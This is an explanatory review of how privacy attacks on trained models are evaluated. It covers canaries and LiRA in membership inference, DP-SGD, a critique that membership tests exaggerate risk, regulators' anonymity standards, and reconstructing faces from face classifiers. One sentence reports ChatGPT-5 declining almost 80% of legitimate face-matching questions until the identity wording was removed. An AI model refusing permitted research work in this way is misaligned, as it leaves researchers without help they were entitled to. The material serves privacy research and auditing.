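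**Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network without labels. The network learns to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same picture, and a simple classifier then learns the labels from those representations. Mislabelled canaries are useless here because the finished models did not memorise their wrong labels, and reproduced them for only 1.3% of the canaries. Aerni and colleagues instead used ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, because they look unlike the rest of the training data.

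The adaptive attack measures how similar the representations of altered copies are. It works best with direct access to the part of the network that produces them. The stronger-test figures for SimCLR and MoCo assume this white-box access. For MoCo on ordinary pictures, adapting the attack raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.6% with black-box access and to 23.6% with white-box access. Using canaries raised the white-box rate further, to 65.0%. Much of MoCo's apparent deterioration therefore comes from giving the attacker more access, which a provider could prevent by offering the model only as an online service.

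### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

Developers of empirical defences often claim a better privacy-utility trade-off than DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence during training and adds noise to mask it. But they usually compare their defence with a DP-SGD model with a moderate privacy guarantee and low accuracy. None of the original evaluations of these five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

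Aerni and colleagues treated DP-SGD as another empirical defence. They used recent improvements to the method and reduced the noise until the models' accuracy was competitive. They required at least 88% accuracy from one model and 91% from another. They tested each with three kinds of canary (mislabelled pictures, ImageNet pictures and uniform images) and reported the highest leakage. They also trained a third model, aiming for 92% accuracy.

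| DP-SGD model | Test accuracy (%) | Usual test (%) | Stronger test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium utility | 88.29 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| High utility | 91.12 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Very high utility | 91.79 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

The high-utility model is more accurate than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both self-supervised models, and it leaks less than any of them. The medium-utility model is about as accurate as HAMP and leaks a tenth as much.

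DP-SGD loses this advantage at higher accuracy. When its accuracy rose from 91.12% to 91.79%, its leakage rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA is more accurate than the resulting model and leaks less, at 52.7%, but neither would be suitable for sensitive data. On these results, DP-SGD is the best choice up to about 91% accuracy. Above that, none of the methods protects the most exposed records well.

The low leakage of these DP-SGD models has been shown only by experiment. The medium-utility model has an ε above 3,000 and the high-utility model an ε above 100 million, so neither has a meaningful guarantee, and a better attack might find more leakage. Aerni and colleagues knew of no adaptive attack on a finished DP-SGD model that outperformed LiRA. In Chen and colleagues' later benchmark, however, LiRA with only five shadow models did much worse than a simpler attack against a DP-SGD model.

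Aerni and colleagues also tested only one dataset, CIFAR-10, because of the computation required, and nearly all their experiments use one network design. These results are enough to show that the usual test can be badly wrong, but the defences might rank differently on medical records or text.

### Later uses of the method

Rita and colleagues reused the method to evaluate their neighbour test. Their LiRA results on CIFAR-10, 69% for RelaxLoss and 12% for DP-SGD, are close to the 74.1% and 9.5% that Aerni and colleagues found. This is a useful check, though not fully independent, because Zhang and Tramèr worked on both papers. Rita and colleagues also extended the tests to CIFAR-100 and to CINIC-10, another set of small images in ten classes.

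Other researchers have adopted the canaries without the rest of the method. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) examines training in which many participants exchange models directly. It uses 600 mislabelled canaries for the image datasets and 1,500 for Purchase100. Some of its attacks identified every canary that was in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Changing which participants exchange models during training reduced the leakage.

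The outlier filter that Modi and colleagues added to DP-SGD is another example of why canaries must suit the defence. Most audits found almost no leakage with the filter, but groups of mislabelled canaries on CIFAR-10 gave a lower bound on ε of up to about 1.4, compared with 2.6 without it. The filter may have more difficulty detecting outliers that resemble one another.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tests a language model trained using DP-SGD with very little noise. The model's loss on unseen text was comparable to that of ordinary training. With the paper's own synthetic canaries, an attack identified more than 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%. The attack did not reach that level with any of the older kinds of canary, so an evaluator who used only those would have underestimated what the model had memorised.

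### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

The sharp rise in leakage near 92% accuracy could be a shortcoming of current defences, or it could be unavoidable. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it is unavoidable. The paper models each class as a mixture of many small groups. The class "bird", for example, includes different species seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

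In a training set of n pictures, some groups have only one picture. If that picture's label can't be predicted from the other pictures, the model must either memorise it or risk getting the whole group wrong. Memorising the label improves accuracy on future pictures if the group makes up about 1/n of the population, but brings almost no benefit if the group is far rarer. A single picture doesn't show how common its group is, so the training procedure must memorise labels in both cases to get the benefit.

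The argument also applies to mislabelled pictures when nothing else in the data contradicts the label, because the best guess is then that the label is correct. When many similar pictures have a different label, memorising the mislabelled one is unnecessary and can do harm.

Feldman proves a lower limit on the cost of not memorising:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

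Here τ₁ is the average share of the population that belongs to a group, given that the group appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, a model that guessed the labels of these examples would get 90% of them wrong. The lowest possible error is about 15%, and guessing would add about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points.

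An example's memorisation score is how much more often models label it correctly when they are trained on it than when they are not. The score therefore equals the advantage, on that example, of a crude attack that guesses "member" whenever the model's label is correct. If the score is 0.9, even this attack has an advantage of 90%.

Differential privacy limits memorisation for the same reason that it limits attacks. If a model would label an example correctly 10% of the time without training on it, then with an ε of 1 it can do so at most 27% of the time after training on it (ignoring δ). Feldman cites private models that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. Without differential privacy, the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8%.

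It is less certain how much a model's accuracy depends on memorisation in practice. The theorem applies most directly to a simplified setting in which each group is a single point. Extending it to real pictures requires assuming that learning one example changes the model's predictions for the rest of its group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later theoretical work that also finds memorisation necessary, but says it is unclear how closely the settings in that work resemble typical datasets.

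Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiments support the mechanism, though the effect on overall accuracy was small. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Aerni and colleagues suggest that Feldman's argument may explain their results above 91%, but they leave a formal proof as an open question. They failed to find a private model at 92%, but this is weaker evidence than a proof because a better training method might still succeed.

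### Protecting one group with another group's data

Some defences use a second dataset, called reference data, from the same source as the training data or a similar one. These defences train the model to respond to both datasets in the same way, so that an attacker cannot tell members from non-members. The reference data may also be private, as they might come from customers who accepted less privacy for a lower price, or from people whose records had already leaked.

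*A Cautionary Tale* (Kaplan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed six such defences. The papers on three of them, including MemGuard, did not discuss whether the reference data needed protection. The papers on the other three treated the data as private but measured its leakage at only one strength of the defence.

To make the problem visible, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on both datasets with an adjustable weight w:

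loss = (1 − w) × loss on training data + w × loss on reference data

At w = 1 the model learns only from the reference data, so the training data are perfectly protected. At w = 0 the reverse is true. If the datasets are the same size, w = 0.5 protects both equally.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this weighted training with two existing defences. Adversarial regularisation trains the model against a simulated attacker, and MMD regularisation penalises differences between the model's outputs on the two datasets. They also corrected a step in adversarial regularisation that had left out part of the calculation for reference data. These are the results on Purchase100, where an attack accuracy of 50% is equivalent to guessing:

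| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy, training data (%) | Attack accuracy, reference data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | 76.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial regularisation, corrected | 82.1 | 61.1 | 57.1 |
| MMD regularisation | 82.5 | 65.7 | 50.0 |
| Weighted, protecting reference data | 84.2 | 68.0 | 50.9 |
| Weighted equally | 87.0 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Weighted, protecting training data | 83.8 | 51.0 | 66.7 |

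In the last row, the model learned almost entirely from the reference data, so it leaks information about the people in that dataset rather than those in the training data. An evaluator who measured only accuracy and training-data leakage would miss this and rate the defence as excellent, because it is more accurate than either existing defence and the attack on the training data does barely better than guessing. The shift was larger on CIFAR-100, where the attack was 50.5% accurate on the training data and 84.0% accurate on the reference data.

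The original adversarial regularisation and MMD regularisation did not shift the leak in this way. Their training data remained exposed, but attack accuracy on their reference data stayed below 51% at every useful level of task accuracy. The corrected version of adversarial regularisation did expose the reference data. Judged only on training-data leakage, it looked strictly better than the original across its range of settings, but the choice between them depends on whether the privacy of people in the training data or the reference data matters more.

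If the reference data are public, leaking them does no harm and the last row is a good result. Otherwise, an evaluation needs to report task accuracy and the leakage from each dataset. Kaplan and colleagues measured leakage as average attack accuracy, so even an equal weighting could leave some people in both datasets much more exposed than others. Placing canaries in both datasets would test for this.

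## Do membership tests exaggerate the danger?

Aerni and colleagues found that the usual membership test misses serious leaks, but Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) think that even this test makes models look more dangerous than they are. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, they argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on it leads developers to give up accuracy for protection they don't need. They note that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in healthcare, particularly in diagnosing rare diseases. Their argument concerns classifiers and other predictive models, and they leave generative models to future work.

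### Five conditions for a real threat

The critique reviews 13 influential attacks, from Shokri and colleagues' to LiRA and RMIA, and the datasets used to test them, which make 61 attack-dataset pairs. Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack a real threat only if it meets five conditions at once:

| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, records that look alike to the attacker share the same confidential value, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered a whole population |
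| No overfitting | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy is at most 5% below the best published | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| Reliable inference | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% of accusations are true when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 pairs |
| Affordable attack | At most one extra model to train, and a fairly simple rule for guessing | 5 of 13 attacks |

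No attack met all of the last four conditions on any dataset. One attack on a model for handwritten digits failed only the condition on computation, because it needed 50 extra models, but it identified just one member.

The count of 16 reliable pairs understates what current attacks can do. Of the other 45 pairs, 35 failed and 10 lacked the necessary figures. Many of the failures came from early attacks, which were designed for high overall accuracy and produced many false positives. LiRA and RMIA passed in nine of their ten pairs, and a capable attacker would use one of those.

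### How precision depends on the prior

Precision is the share of an attack's accusations that are true. It depends on the prior p, the probability before the attack that a candidate is a member:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, so p is 50%. In practice, members are often a small minority of the people an attacker might check. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people with a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rates Aerni and colleagues measured across all pictures. If half of the people are members, the attack flags 2,000 members and 50 non-members as members. If only 1,000 are members, it flags 40 members and 99 non-members, so most of the people it flags are not members.

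For the most exposed picture in the same experiment, the true-positive rate was 99.9%. The formula then gives very different results:

| Prior p | Precision at 4% TPR | Precision at 99.9% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | 91% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an evaluator wants to protect the typical person or the most exposed one. At a prior of 1%, an accusation is probably wrong if it is based on the average rate, but probably right if it is against the most exposed person. An attacker using LiRA can often use the shadow models' scores to tell these cases apart, but one with fewer models than Aerni and colleagues had could not be as sure of the false-positive rate for a single picture.

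For a given prior, precision depends on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which differential privacy limits to e^ε (ignoring δ). With an ε of 1, no attack on anyone, however exposed, can exceed 23% precision at a prior of 10%, or 2.7% at a prior of 1%.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos had already found in *SoK*, a 2023 review with experiments, that models with a small generalisation gap resist black-box attacks. The type of regularisation made little difference, and giving the attacker a large part of the training set helped little. But they measured attack success by accuracy on balanced test sets, a measure that can hide a few badly exposed people.

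The critics' best evidence comes from a companion study, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), which used LiRA and reported precision at low priors. It tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and a classifier of shopping records on Purchase-100. Three of its four authors also wrote the critique, so the two papers are not independent.

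For each training method, they trained 256 copies of the model on random halves of the data. They attacked each copy in turn, using the other 255 as shadow models. They set the attack's threshold as an outsider would have to, using the median threshold from the shadow models.

The baseline followed the original LiRA paper. The anti-overfitting version added more varied changes to the training pictures, dropout and a stronger penalty on large weights. A further version used transfer learning, which starts with a network already trained on another dataset, in this case ImageNet. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the online version of LiRA, with a threshold intended to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

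| Training | Test accuracy (%) | TPR (%) | Precision at p = 10% (%) | Precision at p = 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.63 | 10.2 | 91.9 | 51.2 |
| Anti-overfitting | 94.09 | 2.8 | 72.8 | 21.6 |
| Anti-overfitting and transfer learning | 97.00 | 0.6 | 37.3 | 5.2 |

Leakage fell while accuracy rose, which supports the claim that developers can often improve privacy without losing accuracy. But the gain from transfer learning is partly due to a different network design, and anti-overfitting lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on Purchase-100.

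With a stricter threshold, intended to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%, precision at a prior of 10% was 99.5% for the baseline, 90.9% with anti-overfitting and 70.8% with both anti-overfitting and transfer learning. The attack identified about 1,000 of the 25,000 members for the baseline, 56 with anti-overfitting and 21 with both. With anti-overfitting, the borrowed thresholds gave an actual false-positive rate that averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets.

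Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that the ratio of test loss to training loss predicts LiRA's success well. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher ratio leaked more. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 71.0 for the baseline, 1.88 with anti-overfitting and 1.36 with transfer learning. A developer can calculate the ratio without running an attack. But both losses are averages, so a low ratio does not rule out a few exposed records.

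### Does the attack flag the same records each time?

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds to see whether LiRA identifies the same records after retraining. Each run used its own 256 models, and they counted a picture as flagged in a run if the attack correctly identified it as training data for at least one model. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At a rate of 0.1%, the overlap was 15.2%.

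Requiring 12 runs to agree is a demanding test, because each extra run can only shrink the set they all share. Any two runs overlapped by about 50%. Ranking the pictures by how strongly membership affected their scores was also more stable than applying a threshold. Two runs shared an average of 330 of their 500 most exposed pictures, and about 70% of the pictures that dropped out of the top 1% stayed within the top 3%. The researchers conclude that LiRA is better for ranking records by risk than for picking out a small, fixed set of vulnerable ones.

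LiRA flagged each of 401 pictures, in at least one of the 12 runs, in at least half of the 128 models trained on it and in none of the 128 trained without it. No picture reached that level in every run, and 128 models are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. Even so, some pictures seem to have been highly exposed despite the anti-overfitting measures.

Poor repeatability weakens the case for protecting only a short list of records chosen from one run. But as Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues acknowledge, it does not make a released model safe. An attacker has one particular model, and if that model exposes someone, it does not help them that another training run might not have.

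### Testing the thresholds

The companion study gives reasons to doubt several of the critics' thresholds, which the critics describe as permissive. The overfitting condition uses only accuracy. The baseline CIFAR-10 model passes it easily, with an accuracy gap of 6.3 points, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss, and the companion study treats it as severely overfitted.

Whether an attack meets the reliability condition depends on which false-positive rate a paper reports. For 95% of accusations to be true at a prior of 10%, the true-positive rate must be at least 171 times the false-positive rate. In the critique, LiRA failed this condition on Purchase-100 because its true-positive rate was 4.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 82%. In the companion study, a stricter threshold on another Purchase-100 model gave a precision of 98.8%. An attacker who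 wants more certainty can choose a stricter threshold and accept finding fewer people.

That Purchase-100 model also meets the conditions on overfitting and competitiveness. Its accuracy gap was under 5 points, and its test accuracy of 94.91% exceeds the 90% the critique lists as the best published. LiRA identified about 0.5% of its members, or roughly 500 shoppers, and would count as an effective attack if not for the cost condition. Purchase-100 is a simple dataset, so the result may not carry over to more realistic ones.

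The compute condition rules out attacks that need two or more extra models, on the grounds that an attacker shouldn't have to work harder than the developer. But training even hundreds of models can be quick. The companion study's 256 CIFAR-10 models took about 29 hours. The condition is more reasonable for large language models.

Requiring models to be both competitive and free of overfitting can also exclude the cases that matter most. For the Texas hospital records, the best accuracy listed in the critique is 57%, and two of the models it reviews had gaps of 29 and 47 points between training and test accuracy. LiRA identified 33.2% of members in this dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 97% if 10% of the records tested are members. Many medical datasets are small, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the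 gaps that attackers exploit.

### Must an inference be certain?

The condition on sensitive disclosure rests on what the critics call the membership paradox. Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age and postcode and finds a matching record in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record might belong to someone else who shares both, so she can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the data cover everyone, that doubt disappears, but her membership is already known. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot reveal a confidential attribute unequivocally unless membership is already obvious.

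The argument works when the attacker has only a partial description of someone. It is much weaker when the attacker has the complete record, such as a photograph or an X-ray, as most membership attacks assume. It also fails when everyone in the dataset shares the sensitive attribute, as in Shokri and colleagues' example of a model trained on patients with one disease. Membership then reveals the diagnosis even if most patients are missing from the data. The critics give a similar example involving HIV, and they accept that being in a sensitive dataset can itself be a privacy violation. Yet their condition still requires the data to cover the whole population, which means that no attack could be both informative and a real threat.

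An uncertain inference can also do harm. If an attack raises the probability that a job applicant has a disease from 1% to 29%, an employer may reject the applicant, even though the applicant probably doesn't have the disease. The critics acknowledge that uncertain results can give leads for further investigation. An attacker could combine these results with other evidence.

Another reason auditors use stronger assumptions than the critics do is that they want to know how bad the outcome could be, so they allow for an attacker who knows more than most. A colleague who knows that someone attended a certain clinic might start with a prior of 50% instead of 1%. Even the attack with a 4% true-positive rate would then be right 98% of the time when it identified someone as a member. Attacks also improve, and anyone who has downloaded a model can try newer ones on it later.

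The critics advise checking whether the data could reveal anything sensitive and, if not, avoiding defences that reduce accuracy. That is reasonable for public photographs of objects. For sensitive data, they recommend measures against overfitting and changes to the risky records, such as replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. The companion study supports the measures against overfitting on average, but it did not test them with canaries, which revealed leaks in RelaxLoss that the usual test had missed.

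### What regulators ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent enforcement of the law, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if some people remain exposed. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

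The EDPB sets no maximum for an attack's success rate or for ε, and leaves national regulators to judge each case. They may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should look at measures against overfitting and, "crucially", at techniques such as differential privacy. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. Developers should document who tested the model, how, and what they found.

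A model that fails the anonymity test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using it and must respect people's rights over their data. A developer can therefore keep a more accurate model that leaks some information if they meet these obligations.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, take a similar approach to datasets. The risk of identification must be insignificant for each person, though it need not be zero or equal for everyone. An attack counts if its results are precise and reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat them differently, which is a less strict standard than the certainty the critics demand. Possible attackers include colleagues, journalists and criminals, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It also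 recommends reassessing the risk periodically, because better techniques and new data tend to increase it.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists measures against membership inference and model inversion in *Information security and integrity*, part of its guidance on auditing AI. Organisations should prevent overfitting, limit how many queries one person can make, and consider whether users need to see confidence scores. They should also plan separately for black-box and white-box attacks. The guidance gives no numerical limit on leakage, and the ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* explains that suitable measures depend on the level and type of risk.

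*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems, including privacy attacks, and describes ways to reduce the risks. NIST warns that using differential privacy to defend against corrupted training data may lower accuracy, and advises developers to weigh that trade-off in each application.

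## Do tests based on reconstructed faces measure leakage correctly?

An evaluator can check the results of a membership test because they know which records were in the training set. Model inversion results can't be checked this way, because the attack produces a picture of a face, and a person or a program must judge whether it shows the right person. Two recent papers find opposite faults in the usual procedure. One finds that it overstates leakage by counting failed reconstructions as successes, and the other that it understates leakage by relying on attacks too weak to find what the model contains.

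### Producing and scoring a face

Most current attacks use a generator, a network trained on public photographs of other people, which turns a list of numbers w into a realistic face G(w). The attacker searches for the w that minimises

−ln P(target person | G(w)) + λ × penalty(w)

Here P is the probability that the target model, the model under attack, assigns to the targeted person. The penalty grows as the face becomes less realistic, and λ sets its weight. PPA, the usual attack in high-resolution tests, starts from many random faces, improves them and keeps the best.

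P can't also serve as the score, because the search has already pushed it as high as possible. Evaluators therefore train a second classifier, the evaluation model, on the same private photographs but with a different architecture. A reconstruction counts as a success if the evaluation model's top prediction is the targeted person, and attack accuracy is the share of successes. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) describes the evaluation model as a stand-in for a human judge. It takes little effort to use and is consistent, but attack accuracy depends on both the search and the evaluation model, and either can go wrong.

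### What the defences do

MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and MIDRE are designed to leave less information about faces in the model. MID and BiDO limit how much information about the input picture passes through the model. BiDO also strengthens the dependence between the model's internal representations and the correct label, which recovers some accuracy. TL-DMI keeps private photographs from changing the early layers, because Ho and colleagues found that these layers mattered most for reconstruction, while later layers mattered most for classification.

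MIDRE blanks out squares in the training pictures, so the model never trains on a whole face. This protects against the attack much better than hiding the same number of pixels by leaving out whole pictures. When Tran and colleagues left out a random half of each person's pictures in every round of training, the attack succeeded 87.59% of the time, compared with 15.98% when they blanked out half of every picture.

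Negative label smoothing and Trap-MID interfere with the search. Negative smoothing reverses ordinary label smoothing by making the training targets more extreme. With three classes and a smoothing factor of −0.3, the target for the first class changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any confidence in the other classes. The model becomes extremely confident about almost every input, which has its own drawbacks, and its outputs give little information about how to improve a face. Struppek and colleagues found that negative smoothing reduced attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 14.3% and task accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%.

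Trap-MID gives the search a decoy, which is a faint pattern different for each person. During training, the developer blends each person's pattern into random pictures and labels them as that person. An attack can then achieve a high P by reproducing the pattern instead of the face. Liu and Chen (2024, *Trap-MID*) classified 78.68% of the faces from one attack as containing the decoy, using a test that wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary pictures.

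### Failed reconstructions that pass

Some of the researchers who developed TL-DMI later examined the score that they and others had relied on. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025; accepted for CVPR 2026 Findings) argues that many reconstructions counted as successful do not look like the targeted person. A search that only maximises P can produce a picture with features that classifiers associate with the person but people do not recognise. Such pictures often mislead other classifiers trained on the same data for the same task, including the evaluation model.

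To test this, they attacked a FaceScrub model with PPA and selected the reconstructions that did not match the target. The evaluation model still assigned 89.04% of these failures to the targeted person. As a control, they took the same number of natural photographs of strangers and paired each with a random person from FaceScrub. The evaluation model assigned only 0.94% of these photographs to the paired person. In a similar test on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 97.55% and zero.

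The control shows that the evaluation model does not match just any face to the target, but it doesn't prove that invisible features explain the difference. The model assigns every face to one of 530 people, so it may pick the target for a face that shares only the target's hair, age and face shape. Failed reconstructions probably have some of that resemblance, unlike randomly paired strangers. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a stricter control. Under either explanation, the score counts pictures that would not identify the person.

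Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 setups from earlier work, 23 with undefended models and four with defended ones. They used a multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, as the judge of whether each reconstruction matched. The false-positive rate is the share of the judge's non-matches that the evaluation model accepted. It ranged from 41% to 99% for the undefended models and from 15% to 41% for the defended ones. Four of the undefended setups show how the two scores compare:

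| Attack and target model | Attack accuracy, evaluation model (%) | Attack accuracy, multimodal judge (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91.39 | 28.37 | 90.09 |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18, FaceScrub, generator trained on artworks | 72.50 | 1.56 | 72.21 |
| PLG-MI, VGG-16, CelebA | 98.73 | 73.73 | 99.49 |
| KED-MI, VGG-16, CelebA, generator trained on another photo collection | 42.47 | 38.07 | 41.33 |

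In the first row, the evaluation model accepted 94.58% of the judge's matches and 90.09% of its non-matches, so its answer is almost no help in predicting whether the judge would see a likeness. In the last row, the two attack accuracies are close, but largely by coincidence, because the evaluation model accepted 44.31% of the matches and 41.33% of the non-matches.

### A multimodal model as the judge

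Gemini 2.0, a Google model, was shown each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the pictures showed the same person. It had not been trained to classify these particular people, so it should be less prone to the evaluation model's errors. On natural FaceScrub photographs, it answered "yes" for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching ones.

Gemini was less reliable on reconstructions. Four people labelled each of 300 reconstructed images, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people considered a match, but also 22.88% of those they considered a non-match. If that error rate applied to the first row of the table, the true success rate would be only about 8%, not 28%. The error rate must be lower in the second row, where Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all the images.

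In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the evaluation model. The evaluation model's rate is still far below the average of about 76% across the 23 undefended setups, where Gemini's answers were treated as correct. The human results therefore support the claim that the usual score is inflated, but leave uncertain by how much.

The wording of the question also affects the measured accuracy. Three wordings with the same meaning gave an average attack accuracy of 29.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points, while changing the reference photographs gave a standard deviation of only 0.38 points. ChatGPT-5 declined to answer almost 80% of the questions until the researchers removed wording about identity. It then declined fewer than 2% and was about as accurate as Gemini on natural photographs. An evaluator who uses a model as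 a judge needs to publish the exact model and prompt, and check a sample of its answers against people's.

### Attacks that leave information behind

A low attack accuracy may mean only that the attack was unsuited to the defence. Liu and Chen trained VGG-16 classifiers on photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA and ran several published attacks. The table gives average attack accuracy over five training runs:

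| Defence | Task accuracy (%) | GMI (%) | KED-MI (%) | PLG-MI (%) | LOMMA with KED-MI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.21 | 14.29 | 56.46 | 95.81 | 79.47 |
| MID | 77.89 | 9.88 | 53.24 | 92.72 | 67.72 |
| BiDO | 78.97 | 4.92 | 34.84 | 89.18 | 63.56 |
| Negative label smoothing | 81.99 | 7.80 | 32.45 | 89.38 | 77.67 |
| Trap-MID | 81.37 | 0.24 | 9.24 | 6.23 | 61.25 |

BiDO cuts attack accuracy by about two thirds under GMI, the oldest of these attacks, but by less than a tenth under PLG-MI. PLG-MI is the strongest attack on the undefended model but almost useless against Trap-MID, because it searches for each person separately and so easily finds the decoys. LOMMA is weaker on the undefended model, yet it succeeds ten times as often as PLG-MI against Trap-MID. Under LOMMA, Trap-MID's lead over BiDO is only 2.3 points, less than the variation between training runs. Testing a defence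 with the attack that works best on the undefended model can therefore give a very misleading result.

Liu and Chen tested Trap-MID against an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account, by giving the attacker information about the decoys. The average distance between reconstructions and the nearest private photograph, measured in the evaluation model's internal features, fell from 2,056 to 1,400, where a smaller distance means a closer likeness. They report that Trap-MID still outperformed its rivals, but its distance of 1,400 was no better than the 1,412 for negative label smoothing under the unmodified attack.

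Smith and colleagues tested adaptive attacks more broadly, comparing 13 kinds of model: one undefended, eight with published defences, and four with other training methods. They used the FaceScrub and CelebA datasets and the ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 architectures. Their adapted versions of PPA used the same generator and target models, and changed only how the search measured its progress and how quickly it moved.

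The next table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest" means the highest accuracy reached by the standard attack or either of two adapted versions. The results in the last two columns come from a second evaluation model.

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Standard attack, second evaluator | Strongest attack, second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.764 |
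| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.876 | 0.494 | 0.657 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 | 0.232 | 0.655 |
| MIDRE | 0.456 | 0.704 | 0.343 | 0.552 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.069 | 0.476 |
| MID | 0.391 | 0.590 | 0.219 | 0.364 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.131 | 0.338 |

The rise was largest for negative label smoothing, from 0.105 to 0.692. Even under the standard attack, the eyes, nose and mouth were visible in this model's gradients, so the gradients contained information that the search failed to use. The defence's developers had tested several changes to the attack, but not the combination that later succeeded.

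Undefended models also leak more under the adapted attacks, so a fair comparison must use the strongest attack on both defended and undefended models. In this comparison, negative label smoothing lowers attack accuracy by 0.277, compared with 0.718 under the standard attack. The reduction from Trap-MID shrinks from 0.422 to 0.096. TL-DMI and MID keep most of their benefit, with reductions of 0.510 and 0.379.

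The size of the effect varies. On CelebA, attack accuracy against negative label smoothing rose only from 0.340 to 0.359 with the same architecture. Across both datasets, an adapted attack beat the standard one in 25 of 26 cases on ResNet-152, but some gains were tiny, such as from 0.039 to 0.045, and could be due to chance. When Smith and colleagues applied the same changes to IF-GMI, a different attack, accuracy rose for only three of the 13 models. One of the three was defended with negative label smoothing, and accuracy against it rose from 0.087 to 0.532. An adaptive test therefore has to suit both the attack and the defence.

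### One set of pictures, two scores

The second evaluator has the same architecture as the first, but its training included pictures with small alterations designed to cause errors. This method, called adversarial training, makes a classifier rely more on features that survive small changes, which tend to be visible facial structure.

The two evaluators can give very different scores to the same images. Smith and colleagues attacked a FaceScrub model that had undergone adversarial training, which is not a privacy defence. The standard evaluator gave an attack accuracy of 0.430, and the second gave 0.901. For the undefended model, the standard evaluator gave the higher score, 0.823 against 0.463. On real photographs the evaluators were 96.9% and 93.3% accurate, so a difference in general ability can't explain such large gaps.

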